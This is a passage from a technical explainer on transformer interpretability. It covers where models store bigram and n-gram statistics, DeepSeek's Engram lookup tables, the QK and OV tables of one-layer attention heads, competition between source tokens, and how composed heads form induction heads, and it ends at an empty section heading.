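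Both neurons depend only on the token at their own position, but the model uses their output for a prediction many tokens later. Removing them would damage that prediction without removing any bigram statistics. If the first MLPs of Pythia and GPT-2 do similar work, some of the loss that Chang and Bergen measured may come from attention heads that no longer receive usable inputs. Comparing the damage on tokens that the current token predicts well with the damage on tokens that depend on distant context would help separate this effect from the removal of bigram statistics.

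### Does the search find a circuit or build one?

Training a mask is itself a form of learning. With hundreds of millions of weights to choose from, it might assemble a bigram predictor that the model never uses. Chang and Bergen tested how far this can go by running the search on models with random weights, without any penalty for size:

| Model | Fully trained | Trained embeddings, random layers | Everything random |
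|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.787 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.896 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.759 |

With trained embeddings, random layers do almost as well as trained ones, so much of the information about which tokens follow which must be in the embedding and unembedding matrices. The layers only have to align these two matrices, as the single learned matrix did, and a search through random weights can find weights that do this.

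A correlation above 0.95 is therefore no evidence that training stored bigram statistics in the layers. The subnetwork's location is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Chang and Bergen found the same concentration in the first MLP before training, when the weights were random. They suggest that this concentration may come from the architecture together with the next-token loss, possibly because gradients are larger in early layers. The mask search also relies on gradients, so it could favour the first MLP regardless of where the model keeps its predictions.

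Chang and Bergen reply that the correlations are lower in untrained models, that the subnetworks reproduce properties of the full model's residual stream, and that removing the subnetworks does great damage. The table weakens the first argument, since most of the difference disappears when the random layers are given trained embeddings. The second argument is supported by more than the rotations, because in Pythia 1B the subnetwork also reproduced much of the full model's pattern of which layers have similar activations. In a random subnetwork of the same size, all the layers looked nearly the same.

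They also point to the overlap between the bigram and optimal subnetworks. In Pythia 1B, the two share 15.3 times as many weights as expected by chance, and the optimal subnetwork contains 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork. This shows that the search doesn't settle on arbitrary weights. But the two searches had similar targets in practice, because the sparsest optimal subnetworks resembled the bigram distribution more than they resembled the original model. Much of each bigram subnetwork also lies outside the optimal one. In the original GPT-2 small, the optimal subnetwork contains only 14.3% of the bigram subnetwork.

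Chang and Bergen say that their subnetworks need not be complete and that other weights could also produce bigram predictions. They cite Voita and colleagues, who found neurons in all layers that activate on a specific token and promote the tokens that often follow it.

The results are good evidence that the first layer turns activations towards the next token and that a few weights there matter a lot. They don't show how much of the bigram table is in those weights and how much is in the embeddings. Because GPT-2's embeddings are tied, they can give the direct path only a nearly symmetric table. Some layer therefore has to distinguish "Barack Obama" from "Obama Barack", but the necessary correction could be simple.

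The most useful missing experiment would combine trained embeddings and random layers with a strong penalty on size. The random-layer searches had no such penalty, and the comparison across training changed the embeddings and the layers together. If random layers needed far more than 1.38 million weights to reach 0.959, that would be evidence that Pythia 1B's trained layers contain something specific to bigrams.

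These results all come from small, old models, including GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023), and the largest has about a billion parameters. The plateau near 10 million weights held in models from 70 million to a billion parameters, but it is unknown whether it holds in models hundreds of times larger.

### How often short contexts match the model's choice

A model can contain a good bigram predictor but seldom follow it. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measures how often simple counts from the training text agree with a transformer's predictions. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, so an n-gram rule predicts the next token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. Nguyen extends this with rules that, for each recent token, either require a match, ignore the token altogether, or accept any token in its place. Each rule's prediction is based on counts of what came next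 at all matching places in the training text.

For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows exactly these words, another counts what follows "the dog", and a third counts what follows "the", any single word, and "dog". Nguyen modelled the options loosely on what attention can do with a token. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules.

He trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 had written. At each position in 100 new stories, he picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. He also tried a single fixed rule, called backoff, which always uses the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training text, up to a set limit. The table gives the percentage of positions where the rule and the model had the same most likely next token:

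| Maximum tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rule at each position | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Backoff | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

A slightly different measure of distance raises the final 78.0% to 79%. On Wikipedia, the corresponding figure is 68%.

The first column is the most relevant to current-token predictions. With one token of context, the only rules are the bigram table and the overall token frequencies. These rules match the model's top prediction 30% of the time. In the other 70%, earlier tokens or something the rules don't capture has changed the top prediction. A match doesn't show that a bigram path produced the prediction, because the wider context may favour the same word.

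The 79% figure needs more caution because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and a larger set of rules gives more chances to match it. Backoff doesn't use the model's prediction to choose a rule, and it reaches only 56.7%. Nguyen says his rules describe predictions but don't explain them, because we can't use them to tell in advance which rule will fit. He did find that when five models trained on differently shuffled data agreed closely on a prediction, some rule usually came close to it, even if the context was rare in the training text.

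Later results suggest that n-grams describe larger models less well. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) finds that the rank correlation between next-token probabilities and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia falls from 0.57 in Pythia 70M to 0.44 in Pythia 2.8B. In Chang and Bergen's full models, the correlation with bigrams also falls, from 0.737 in Pythia 70M to 0.632 in Pythia 1B.

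This needn't mean that larger models store fewer local patterns. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites evidence that larger OPT models have more neurons that respond to only a few specific n-grams. A larger model could store more n-gram statistics while its predictions follow them less often, because its other paths contribute more.

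### Giving local statistics their own table

Some designers have avoided the question of where a model keeps local statistics by adding a table for them. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have a bigram table with one entry for every pair of tokens. The model takes the entries for the current token and adds them to the final logits. In the notation of the direct path, the current token's contribution before any layer acts becomes

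$$(W_U W_E + B)\, x_n ,$$

where $B$ is the new table. Unlike $W_U W_E$, it has no rank limit, so it can represent any set of bigram preferences exactly.

In the sparsest of these models, only about one weight in a thousand can be nonzero, so memorising bigrams in the layers uses up scarce weights. Gao and colleagues added the table so that bigram frequencies wouldn't take up space in the MLPs and attention layers, and found that it lowered the loss. They could make it dense because each entry has an obvious meaning. The approach doesn't scale well to large vocabularies. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the table would have about twenty times as many entries as GPT-2 small has parameters.

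The attention heads that Gao and colleagues traced do work that no bigram table could do. Besides the head that copies the type of a quotation mark, they found one that averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to estimate how deeply a list is nested. Two other heads, in successive layers, determine whether a variable holds a set or a string. In these tasks the last token is the same whichever answer is correct, so the model has to use earlier tokens. However, Gao and colleagues didn't compare the heads with those of a model without the table, and a normal model needs heads for these tasks too. The lower loss is consistent with the table freeing space in the layers, but it could also come simply from a better bigram predictor.

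DeepSeek's Engram is a much larger table, designed for general language models. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) motivate it by noting that names and fixed phrases are local and unchanging, yet a transformer has to recompute them each time. In an earlier analysis they cite, a language model's vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a country after the first layers, a royal title after the fourth, and Diana herself only after the sixth.

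Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens in its tables. There are too many possible sequences for each to have its own entry, so a hash function assigns them to a limited number of slots. Eight separate hash functions for each sequence length make it unlikely that two sequences share all their slots. The model joins the retrieved vectors into one vector $e_t$ and computes a gate from it and the residual stream $h_t$:

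$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h_t \cdot \bar k_t}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad k_t = W_K e_t .$$

The bars mean that the model first normalises both vectors. It then adds $\alpha_t W_V e_t$ to the residual stream, along with the output of a small convolution over nearby positions. (The models of Cheng and colleagues have four parallel residual streams with a gate for each, which the formula leaves out.)

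This lookup differs from a bigram table in two ways. First, it depends on the previous token or two as well as the current one, so it supplies information about token combinations that would otherwise have to pass through attention. Second, its effect depends on the wider context. In a text that ends "Later, Barack", the lookup retrieves the same vector whatever came before those words. But the gate is computed from a residual stream that attention has already updated, so it can reduce the vector's effect if the text has introduced Barack Smith.

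The best layer for the module reflects this need for context. In tests on a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best in layer 2. It did slightly worse in layer 1, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the gate having no attention output to use there. It also did worse in later layers, presumably because the early layers had already done some of the computation that the lookup could have replaced.

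The main comparison was between two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. In such models, each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. One model had 72 of these MLPs per layer, while the other had 55 and put the saved parameters into a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram memory, with modules in layers 2 and 15. The Engram model had a lower validation loss (1.622 against 1.634) and better scores on factual tests, such as MMLU (60.4 against 57.4). The gain was larger on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.9 against 50.9).

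Cheng and colleagues argue that the lookup frees attention to deal with distant context. Their best evidence comes from tests on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. To keep overall model quality from explaining any gain, they compared an earlier version of the Engram model with a finished model without Engram that had about the same loss. After the same extra training on long texts, the Engram model scored 97.0 to the other model's 84.2 at retrieving several planted facts, and 87.2 to its 77.0 at tracking the values of variables. The Engram model did better on six of the eight types of task and slightly worse on the other two, finding a single planted fact and listing common words, although the paper claims gains on every measure.

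The table may also help by leaving more layers free for later processing. Cheng and colleagues compared activations in the two models and found that layer 5 with Engram was most similar to about layer 12 without it. They made the comparison at the last token of named entities, where a lookup of recent tokens should help most, so the difference may be smaller at other tokens. Still, the extra layers could explain better long-text scores even if the attention heads divided their work as before.

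Turning off the trained model's memory table cut scores on factual tests to 29–44% of their original values, while scores on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text, stayed at 81–93%. The paper acknowledges that removing a component the model relied on throughout training can cause other disruption, so these figures don't measure exactly how much knowledge the table holds. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the model uses the table mainly for stored associations and attention mainly for the input text.

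None of these experiments examines the attention heads themselves. A direct test would count the heads in each model that attend mainly to the previous one or two tokens. If Engram takes over local processing from attention, the model with Engram should have fewer of these heads.

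## What does one layer of attention add?

Engram looks up only the last two or three tokens, while an attention head can use a token from anywhere earlier in the text. We can see what this adds to the direct path in the earlier model with one layer of attention and no MLP. Two tables describe each of its heads, and we can compute both from the weights without running the model.

### Two tables for each head

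The first table governs where the head attends. The score that the current token $x_n$ gives to a source token $x_j$, before scaling and the softmax, is the dot product of a query and a key:

$$(W_Q W_E x_n)\cdot(W_K W_E x_j) = x_n^\top\, \underbrace{W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E}_{\text{expanded QK matrix}}\; x_j , \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The expanded QK matrix has a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible source token. The expanded OV matrix from the path expansion, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, also has a column for each possible source token, but it has a row for each possible next token.

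Suppose the QK matrix has a large entry in row $B$, column $A$, and the OV matrix has a large entry in row $C$, column $A$. When the current token is $B$ and $A$ occurs earlier, the head attends to $A$ and raises the logit of $C$. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern, "$A$ ... $B\,C$", a skip-trigram. In one of their examples, "Israel" appears earlier in the text, the current token is "K", and the head raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

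Adding the same number to a whole row of the QK matrix changes no attention weight, so we can't compare entries from different rows, such as those for "K" and "in". A small entry also doesn't prove that the model lacks a skip-trigram, since another head may supply it. Each table is also as large as the direct-path table, with billions of entries for a typical vocabulary.

The two tables also leave out position. The models of Elhage and colleagues add a position vector, made of sines and cosines, to the inputs of the queries and keys. Shifting the position by a fixed number of tokens rotates this vector, so a head can learn the rotation that matches a given distance. A few heads in the one-layer models depend mainly on distance, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before it. A head like this can help predict what follows "'t", where it matters whether the previous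 token was "can" or "don".

### Copying

Most heads in these models use much of their capacity for copying. In a copying head, attending to a token raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK matrix limits this copying by making the head attend mostly to tokens that could plausibly come next.

In "Barack Smith spoke first. Later, Barack", a copying head can attend from the final "Barack" to "Smith", since a surname often follows a first name, and raise the score of "Smith". It would do much the same if the text began with "Jane Smith", because the score for "Smith" depends on "Smith", the current token and the distance between them, not on the word before "Smith". Using the fact that "Smith" followed "Barack" earlier requires an induction head, which in these models needs a second layer.

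Split words allow one exception. For example, "Ralph" has no space before it when it follows an opening quotation mark, so it is split into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in this case. From "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". The QK entry links "R" to " Ralph", and the OV entry links " Ralph" to "alph". The head can complete a name from earlier in the text, much as an induction head would, because the single token " Ralph" contains both the part to match and the part to predict.

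### The eigenvalue test

A head's expanded OV matrix $M$ has billions of entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to summarize how much the head copies. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, then attending to the mixture of tokens in $v$ raises the logits of the same mixture. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries. For example, it might be positive for plural words and negative for singular ones, so that attending to a word in either group raises the logits of words in that group and lowers those of words in the other.

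Adhikari sums up the eigenvalues with the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} ,$$

which is 1 when they are all positive and $-1$ when they are all negative. A random matrix should score near zero, since positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely, and the untrained weights of Elhage and colleagues behaved like random matrices in this respect. After training, they judged from the eigenvalues that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying. The calculation is cheap. The nonzero eigenvalues of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ are also those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has only 64 rows and columns in a model with heads of that width.

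Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so it gets the highest possible score. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, and its sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so a positive sum guarantees copying only on average. Here the average is 2 because the second token raises its own logit by 5.

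The test can also give a high score to a table that has no effect on predictions. A table with a 1 in every entry has one positive eigenvalue and the rest are zero, so it also scores 1. But it adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting each column's mean before computing the eigenvalues would fix this.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the diagonal directly and measured how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's. These measures agreed with the eigenvalues and with the team's own reading of the tables, so it is reasonable to believe that most of the heads copy. It is less clear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms without repeating any particular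 word.

### "Keep in bay"

A head stores its skip-trigrams in two matrices. The QK matrix relates the current token to the source token, and the OV matrix relates the source token to the next token. Because neither matrix relates all three tokens, one head can hold only certain sets of skip-trigrams.

Take "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Let $\alpha$ be the attention weight on "keep" when the current token is "in", and $\beta$ the weight when it is "at". Let $m$ and $b$ be the entries for "mind" and "bay" in the "keep" column of the OV matrix. By attending to "keep", the head adds these amounts to the logits:

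| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | $\alpha m$ | $\alpha b$ |
| "at" | $\beta m$ | $\beta b$ |

Attention weights are never negative, so raising "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" requires $m$ and $b$ to be positive. The head must then also raise "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues call this a bug, although they think the tradeoff probably helps the model overall. They found many cases of the bug in the trained tables.

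The head changes the log-odds of "mind" over "bay" by $\alpha(m-b)$ after "in" and by $\beta(m-b)$ after "at". These changes have the same sign, so attending to "keep" can't shift the odds towards "mind" after "in" and towards "bay" after "at". It can only raise the scores of both words relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

The direct path can favor "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", because "in mind" and "at bay" are more common than "in bay" and "at mind". Suppose the direct path gives "mind" a logit 3 higher than "bay" after "in", and the head adds 4 to both logits. "Bay" is still about 20 times less likely than "mind", but its odds relative to a word whose logit the head doesn't change are about 55 times higher than before. The direct path masks most of the error but doesn't remove it. Elhage and colleagues expected other effects to mask such errors at least partly in larger models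 too, but they didn't measure how much the errors worsened predictions.

A model with several heads can spread conflicting skip-trigrams among them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal notes from the AI company where Elhage and colleagues worked, reports testing this on small one-layer transformers. The training sequences were random except that certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These shared a source token but had different continuations, like the two phrases with "keep". When these skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads, so a single head's tables gave a misleading picture of what the model computed.

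Language models seem to do something similar. In 2025 Anthropic reported significant evidence that they spread attention features (relations between pairs of tokens that heads act on) across several heads and even layers. These features also differ in how many dimensions they use to carry information. A skip-trigram needs only one, while copying a large amount of information takes many. The researchers found a continuous range with no typical value, which suggests that skip-trigrams are one end of a spectrum rather than a separate kind of feature.

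### Competition between source tokens

Elhage and colleagues compared understanding one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression, in that the tables contain far too much to hold in mind but the algorithm is no mystery. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that a one-layer transformer can compute things that no sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams can. The softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among the source tokens, so the effect of one depends on which others are present.

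His example has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and has to predict the fourth, which is T when A appears with C or B with D, and F otherwise. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. No single earlier letter helps, because T and F are equally likely given A, B, C or D alone.

A sum of skip-trigrams gives the logit of T minus the logit of F the form

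$$s = q + f(\text{first letter}) + g(\text{second letter}) ,$$

where $q$ is the contribution of Q. Correct predictions require $s$ to be positive for AC and BD and negative for AD and BC. But

$$s(A,C) + s(B,D) = 2q + f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D) = s(A,D) + s(B,C) .$$

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of $f$, $g$ and $q$ works.

Two attention heads can solve the problem. When the current token is Q, the first head gives B a score of 10, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q a score of $-10$. (Shlegeris used 100,000, but 10 already puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the highest-scoring letter.) The first head's OV matrix raises the logit of T for C and of F for D, and does nothing for the other letters. The second head swaps the scores of A and B, and its OV matrix raises the logit of F for C and of T for D.

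| Text | First head attends to | and raises | Second head attends to | and raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | T | A | nothing |
| ADQ | D | F | A | nothing |
| BCQ | B | nothing | C | F |
| BDQ | B | nothing | D | T |

B switches off the first head by drawing the attention that would otherwise have gone to C or D, while adding nothing to any logit itself.

Shlegeris also gave a hypothetical example of this in a language model. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles but, in Python code, attend strongly to keywords and write nothing. Someone reading the head's skip-trigrams one at a time would expect it to suggest nouns in Python files too. He also mentioned an informal attempt to describe a trained model as a sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams, which worked somewhat but not very well.

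*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* gives a clearer trained example. The model has one layer with two heads. It reads a sequence containing two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and must output the token assigned to that pair, whatever their order. Each head learned a strict ranking of the signal tokens and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. The first head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second's was 1, 4, 3, 2.

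If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. This can happen only if there is no 2, so the head raises the outputs for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which can happen only if there is no 1, so it raises the outputs for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. Only the output for 3 and 4 gets a contribution from both heads. Each head's output therefore reflects tokens that it doesn't attend to.

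The task didn't require this method. The same researchers found that one head is enough if it has at least four dimensions, since it can attend to both signal tokens and add their contributions. Even so, models with two five-dimensional heads learned the rankings. This supports Shlegeris's view that ordinary training can easily find solutions that use competition, although the data were artificial and the model was tiny.

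### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, who led the work of Elhage and colleagues, replied that he would still describe the four-string model in terms of skip-trigrams, but ones that compete. He compared them to proteins, which bind to each other with different strengths, so that one that binds more strongly can block a weaker one. The binding strengths are still a correct description as long as we remember the blocking. Olah said he had known about the competition but hadn't realised it could produce this behaviour.

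This reflects a wider disagreement. Shlegeris doubts that we can understand a model without referring to the texts it processes, because its internal workings depend so closely on facts about those texts. Olah agrees that such texts are useful evidence, but he wants explanations that also hold for unfamiliar inputs, because he sees the point of the research as finding out whether models will be safe on those inputs. Similarly, a list of which proteins block which in practice may be simpler than a table of binding strengths, but it can fail in unusual conditions.

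He gave an example from his own work. When he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, he soon found a partial explanation. That explanation failed when he returned to the full range of training text, where many of the same components mostly did other things. He called the investigation casual, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

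The four-string model partly supports both Olah and Shlegeris. Suppose it receives ABCQ, which is unlike any of its training strings. We can predict what it will do from the tables, but not from the description "the model computes XOR". The first head attends to B, the second attends to A, and neither raises T or F. But to work this out, we need the scores of all the letters in the string. The entry that links C to T in the first head has no effect here, and we can't see that from the entry alone. The tables and the softmax together determine everything a one-layer model does, as Olah says, but Shlegeris is right that we can't understand the tables one entry at a time.

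### Finding the name that occurs once

Adhikari cites Shlegeris's argument as a starting point for his study of indirect object identification. In the usual English version, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Adhikari reduced the task to sequences of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a second marker. The model then predicts the name that wasn't repeated. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

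He trained attention-only models with a residual stream of width 8. He split this width among the heads in each layer, so adding a head didn't add parameters.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| No layers | About 1/6 probability for each name |
| One layer, one head | About 1/2 for each of the two names in the text |
| One layer, two heads | 100% accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no position vectors | About 70% accuracy |

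When the layer has two heads, the first attends to the names in the first two positions and adds both to the prediction. The second adds roughly the difference between the correct name and the repeated one. Together they raise the correct name and largely cancel the repeated one, though the second head also adds some of what the first does.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because every training batch contained all 60 sequences on which Adhikari tested the model. He also describes the task as beyond bigram and skip-gram models, but skip-trigrams that depend on position can solve this fixed template. They can add 1 to the logit of the name in each of the first two positions and subtract 1 from the logit of the name in the third. For "John Mary Mary", John gets 1 and Mary gets $1 - 1 = 0$. For "John Mary John", the values are reversed. Absent names get 0, so the right name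 always has the highest logit, and multiplying all the numbers by a large constant makes its probability as high as we like.

Two heads can do this, one copying from the first two positions and one subtracting from the third. A single head can't, because its OV matrix adds the same column for "Mary" wherever the name appears. The trained model seems close to this two-head solution. Adhikari replaced all the name embeddings with their average, so the heads could distinguish the names only by position. The first head still attended to the first two names, and the second attended mostly to the third.

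He also reports that the second head consistently attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated. It can't do so for every pair of names. For any two positions $i$ and $j$, the softmax gives

$$\frac{A_{n,i}}{A_{n,j}} = e^{s_i - s_j} ,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scaled scores. In a one-layer model, $s_i$ depends only on the token at $i$, the current token and their positions. The ratio between the weights on "John" and "Mary" in the first two positions is therefore the same whether the third name is "John" or "Mary". The pattern can hold on average over many pairs, because a repeated name with a high score draws attention away from both of the others, but not for each pair separately.

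The weaker result, without position vectors, is better evidence for competition. A sum of skip-trigrams that ignores position can depend only on how many times each name occurs. Since its loss is convex, the best such sum treats all six names alike, so each occurrence of a name multiplies its odds by the same factor $t$. The right name occurs once, the repeated name twice, and the other four not at all, which gives the right name a probability of

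$$\frac{t}{t^2 + t + 4} .$$

This peaks at 20% when $t = 2$. Adhikari's model gave the right name about 67% on average. It had no MLP and no second layer, so the improvement probably comes from names competing for attention.

Adhikari contrasts his two heads with the circuit for the English task in GPT-2 small, which uses heads in several layers. He suggests that training on many tasks at once may make circuits needlessly complex. But names in ordinary English don't always occupy the same positions, so GPT-2 can't rely on the shortcut that solves his template. Using sequences of varying length would make the comparison fairer.

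### Heads that attend to the current token

So far the heads have mostly used earlier tokens, but a head can also attend to its own position. With the attention weights fixed, the current token's total contribution to the logits of a one-layer model is

$$W_U \Big( I + \sum_h A^h_{n,n} W^h_{OV} \Big) W_E\, x_n .$$

The identity matrix $I$ gives the direct path, and each head adds a correction proportional to the weight it puts on the current token. At the first position of a text, that weight is one because there is no other token to attend to.

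A head that attends only to its own position makes a bigram prediction, because it uses only the current token, even though its output reaches the logits through an attention path. Treating the heads' entire contribution as the effect of context would therefore overstate how much the model uses earlier tokens.

These corrections can make up for the direct path's weaknesses. The expression in brackets is in the same position as the learned matrix that Chang and Bergen used to improve the direct path's bigram predictions. The expression can also break the symmetry that tied embeddings impose, since $W_{OV}$ needn't be symmetric.

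Heads of this kind can also weaken the direct path. Elhage and colleagues saw some heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose $W_{OV}$ has large negative eigenvalues. They suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. For example, a head that wrote $-\tfrac{1}{2} W_E x_n$ would halve the direct path's effect on every logit.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes a way to avoid the "keep in bay" error with two heads that both attend to the current token. The researchers trained a small model on skip-trigrams that share a source token, such as "0 ... 1 4" and "0 ... 2 5". In outline, the solution works as follows:

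| Text | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ... 1 | Attends to 1, raises 4 | Attends to 0, adds nothing | Raises 4 |
| 0 ... 2 | Attends to 2, raises 5 | Attends to 0, adds nothing | Raises 5 |
| 1, with no 0 | Attends to 1, raises 4 | Attends to 1, lowers 4 equally | No effect |
| 2, with no 0 | Attends to 2, raises 5 | Attends to 2, lowers 5 equally | No effect |

The first head always makes the bigram prediction, and the second cancels it unless 0 is present. This works for many skip-trigrams that share a source. For the English phrases, one head would raise "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at" in every text, and the other would cancel both unless "keep" had occurred. The pair would never raise "bay" after "in". The trained models were less tidy. Each head handled some of the skip-trigrams in both ways.

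If a model's direct path can store the necessary bigrams, it could replace the first head, and the one remaining head would only need to cancel the direct path's prediction when the context doesn't support it. It would do this by attending to the current token, with a strength that depends on the earlier text. Even the part of a head's output that comes from the current token can therefore carry information about context.

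## How do attention heads in successive layers carry out an algorithm?

In a one-layer model, every query, key and value comes from the embedding of a single token. Second-layer heads read a residual stream that the first-layer heads have already written to, so their queries, keys and values can carry information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues call this "composition". Two heads can then carry out a short algorithm, in which the second head attends to a position because of something the first head wrote there.

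### Three kinds of composition

Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let $a_j$ be the combined output of the first-layer heads at that position. A second-layer head reads the sum $e_j + a_j$. Before scaling and the softmax, position $n$ gives position $j$ the score

$$
\begin{aligned}
(e_n + a_n)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j + a_j) ={}& \underbrace{e_n^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{embeddings only}} + \underbrace{a_n^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{query composition}} \\
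&+ \underbrace{e_n^\top W_{QK}\, a_j}_{\text{key composition}} + \underbrace{a_n^\top W_{QK}\, a_j}_{\text{both}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

Query composition and key composition both change where the second head attends. With query composition, this depends on information that an earlier head moved from the context to the current position. With key composition, the second head can attend to a position because of what an earlier head wrote there, even if the token at that position would not attract attention by itself.

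Value composition changes what the second head moves. When the head attends to position $j$, it adds $A^2_{n,j} W^2_{OV}(e_j + a_j)$ to the stream at $n$. The $a_j$ part has already passed through a first-layer head and is the contribution of the virtual attention head in the path expansion, which behaves like a single head. Query and key composition can't be reduced to a single head this way because they affect the scores before the softmax.

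Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already supply information from that position. They also point out that there are many virtual heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. In their two-layer model, however, virtual heads made little difference to the loss, and key composition was the kind of composition that mattered.

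### An induction head, step by step

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. In "Barack Smith spoke first. Later, Barack", two heads do this together:

1. At "Smith", a first-layer head attends to the previous position and adds a transformed copy of the "Barack" embedding to the stream. The stream at "Smith" now holds the embedding of "Smith" and a record that the previous token was "Barack". The same head leaves such a record at every position, so "spoke" gets a record of "Smith".
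2. At the final "Barack", a second-layer head makes a query from the embedding of "Barack".
3. The query matches the key at "Smith", because that key includes the record of "Barack".
4. The second head attends to "Smith", and its OV circuit copies the embedding of "Smith" in a form that raises the logit of "Smith".

If the text began with "Jane Smith" instead, the record at "Smith" would be of "Jane", and the query wouldn't match it. A copying head in a one-layer model can't distinguish the two cases.

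The third step uses the key-composition term. Writing out $a_j$ for the one first-layer head involved gives

$$
e_n^\top W^2_{QK}\, a_j = x_n^\top \underbrace{W_E^\top W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} W_E}_{M} \sum_i A^1_{j,i}\, x_i .
$$

If the first head attends only to the previous token, the sum is $x_{j-1}$, and the term is the entry of $M$ in the row for the current token and the column for the token at position $j-1$. For induction, the diagonal entries of $M$ must be large, so that the score is high at exactly the positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token.

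Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. The identity matrix $\text{Id}$ means the query uses information from its own position. The attention pattern $A^{h_{-1}}$ moves the key's information forward by one token, and $W$ compares the two.

The second head's query has to come from the embedding, carried directly through the residual stream. At the final "Barack", the first-layer head wrote the comma before it, so a query made from that output would match the wrong token. The copied value also has to come from the embedding, because the first-layer head wrote "Barack" at "Smith", and copying that output would raise the score of "Barack" again. Two of the second head's three inputs, the query and the value, therefore bypass the first layer as the direct path does, but they end at a head instead of the unembedding.

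The second head must also avoid matching the query against raw embeddings. If $e_n^\top W^2_{QK} e_j$ were large whenever the two tokens were the same, the second head would attend to both occurrences of "Barack" instead of to "Smith". It can avoid this if the first head writes its records in directions that the embeddings don't use and $W^2_{QK}$ reads the key from those directions. A start marker also helps, because a head at the first position can attend only to that position. Without the marker, the opening "Barack" would get a record of "Barack" and match the query.

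The size of the matching score matters because the softmax spreads attention over the whole text. Suppose the matching position scores 5 and every other position scores 0. With nine positions, including the start marker, "Smith" gets 95% of the attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens it would get only 13%, and the score would have to rise to about 10 to get back to 95%. If "Barack" has occurred several times, all the matches score equally, and each token that followed it gets attention in proportion to how often it did so. The head then acts as a bigram table for this one text, whereas the direct path's table is the same for every text.

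Models that put position vectors in the residual stream can do induction another way. A first-layer head could attend from the last "Barack" to the first and copy its position. A second-layer head could then use that position in its query to attend to the token after the first "Barack". This would be query composition. Elhage and colleagues' models can't use this method because they keep positions out of the residual stream.

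### Evidence from a two-layer model

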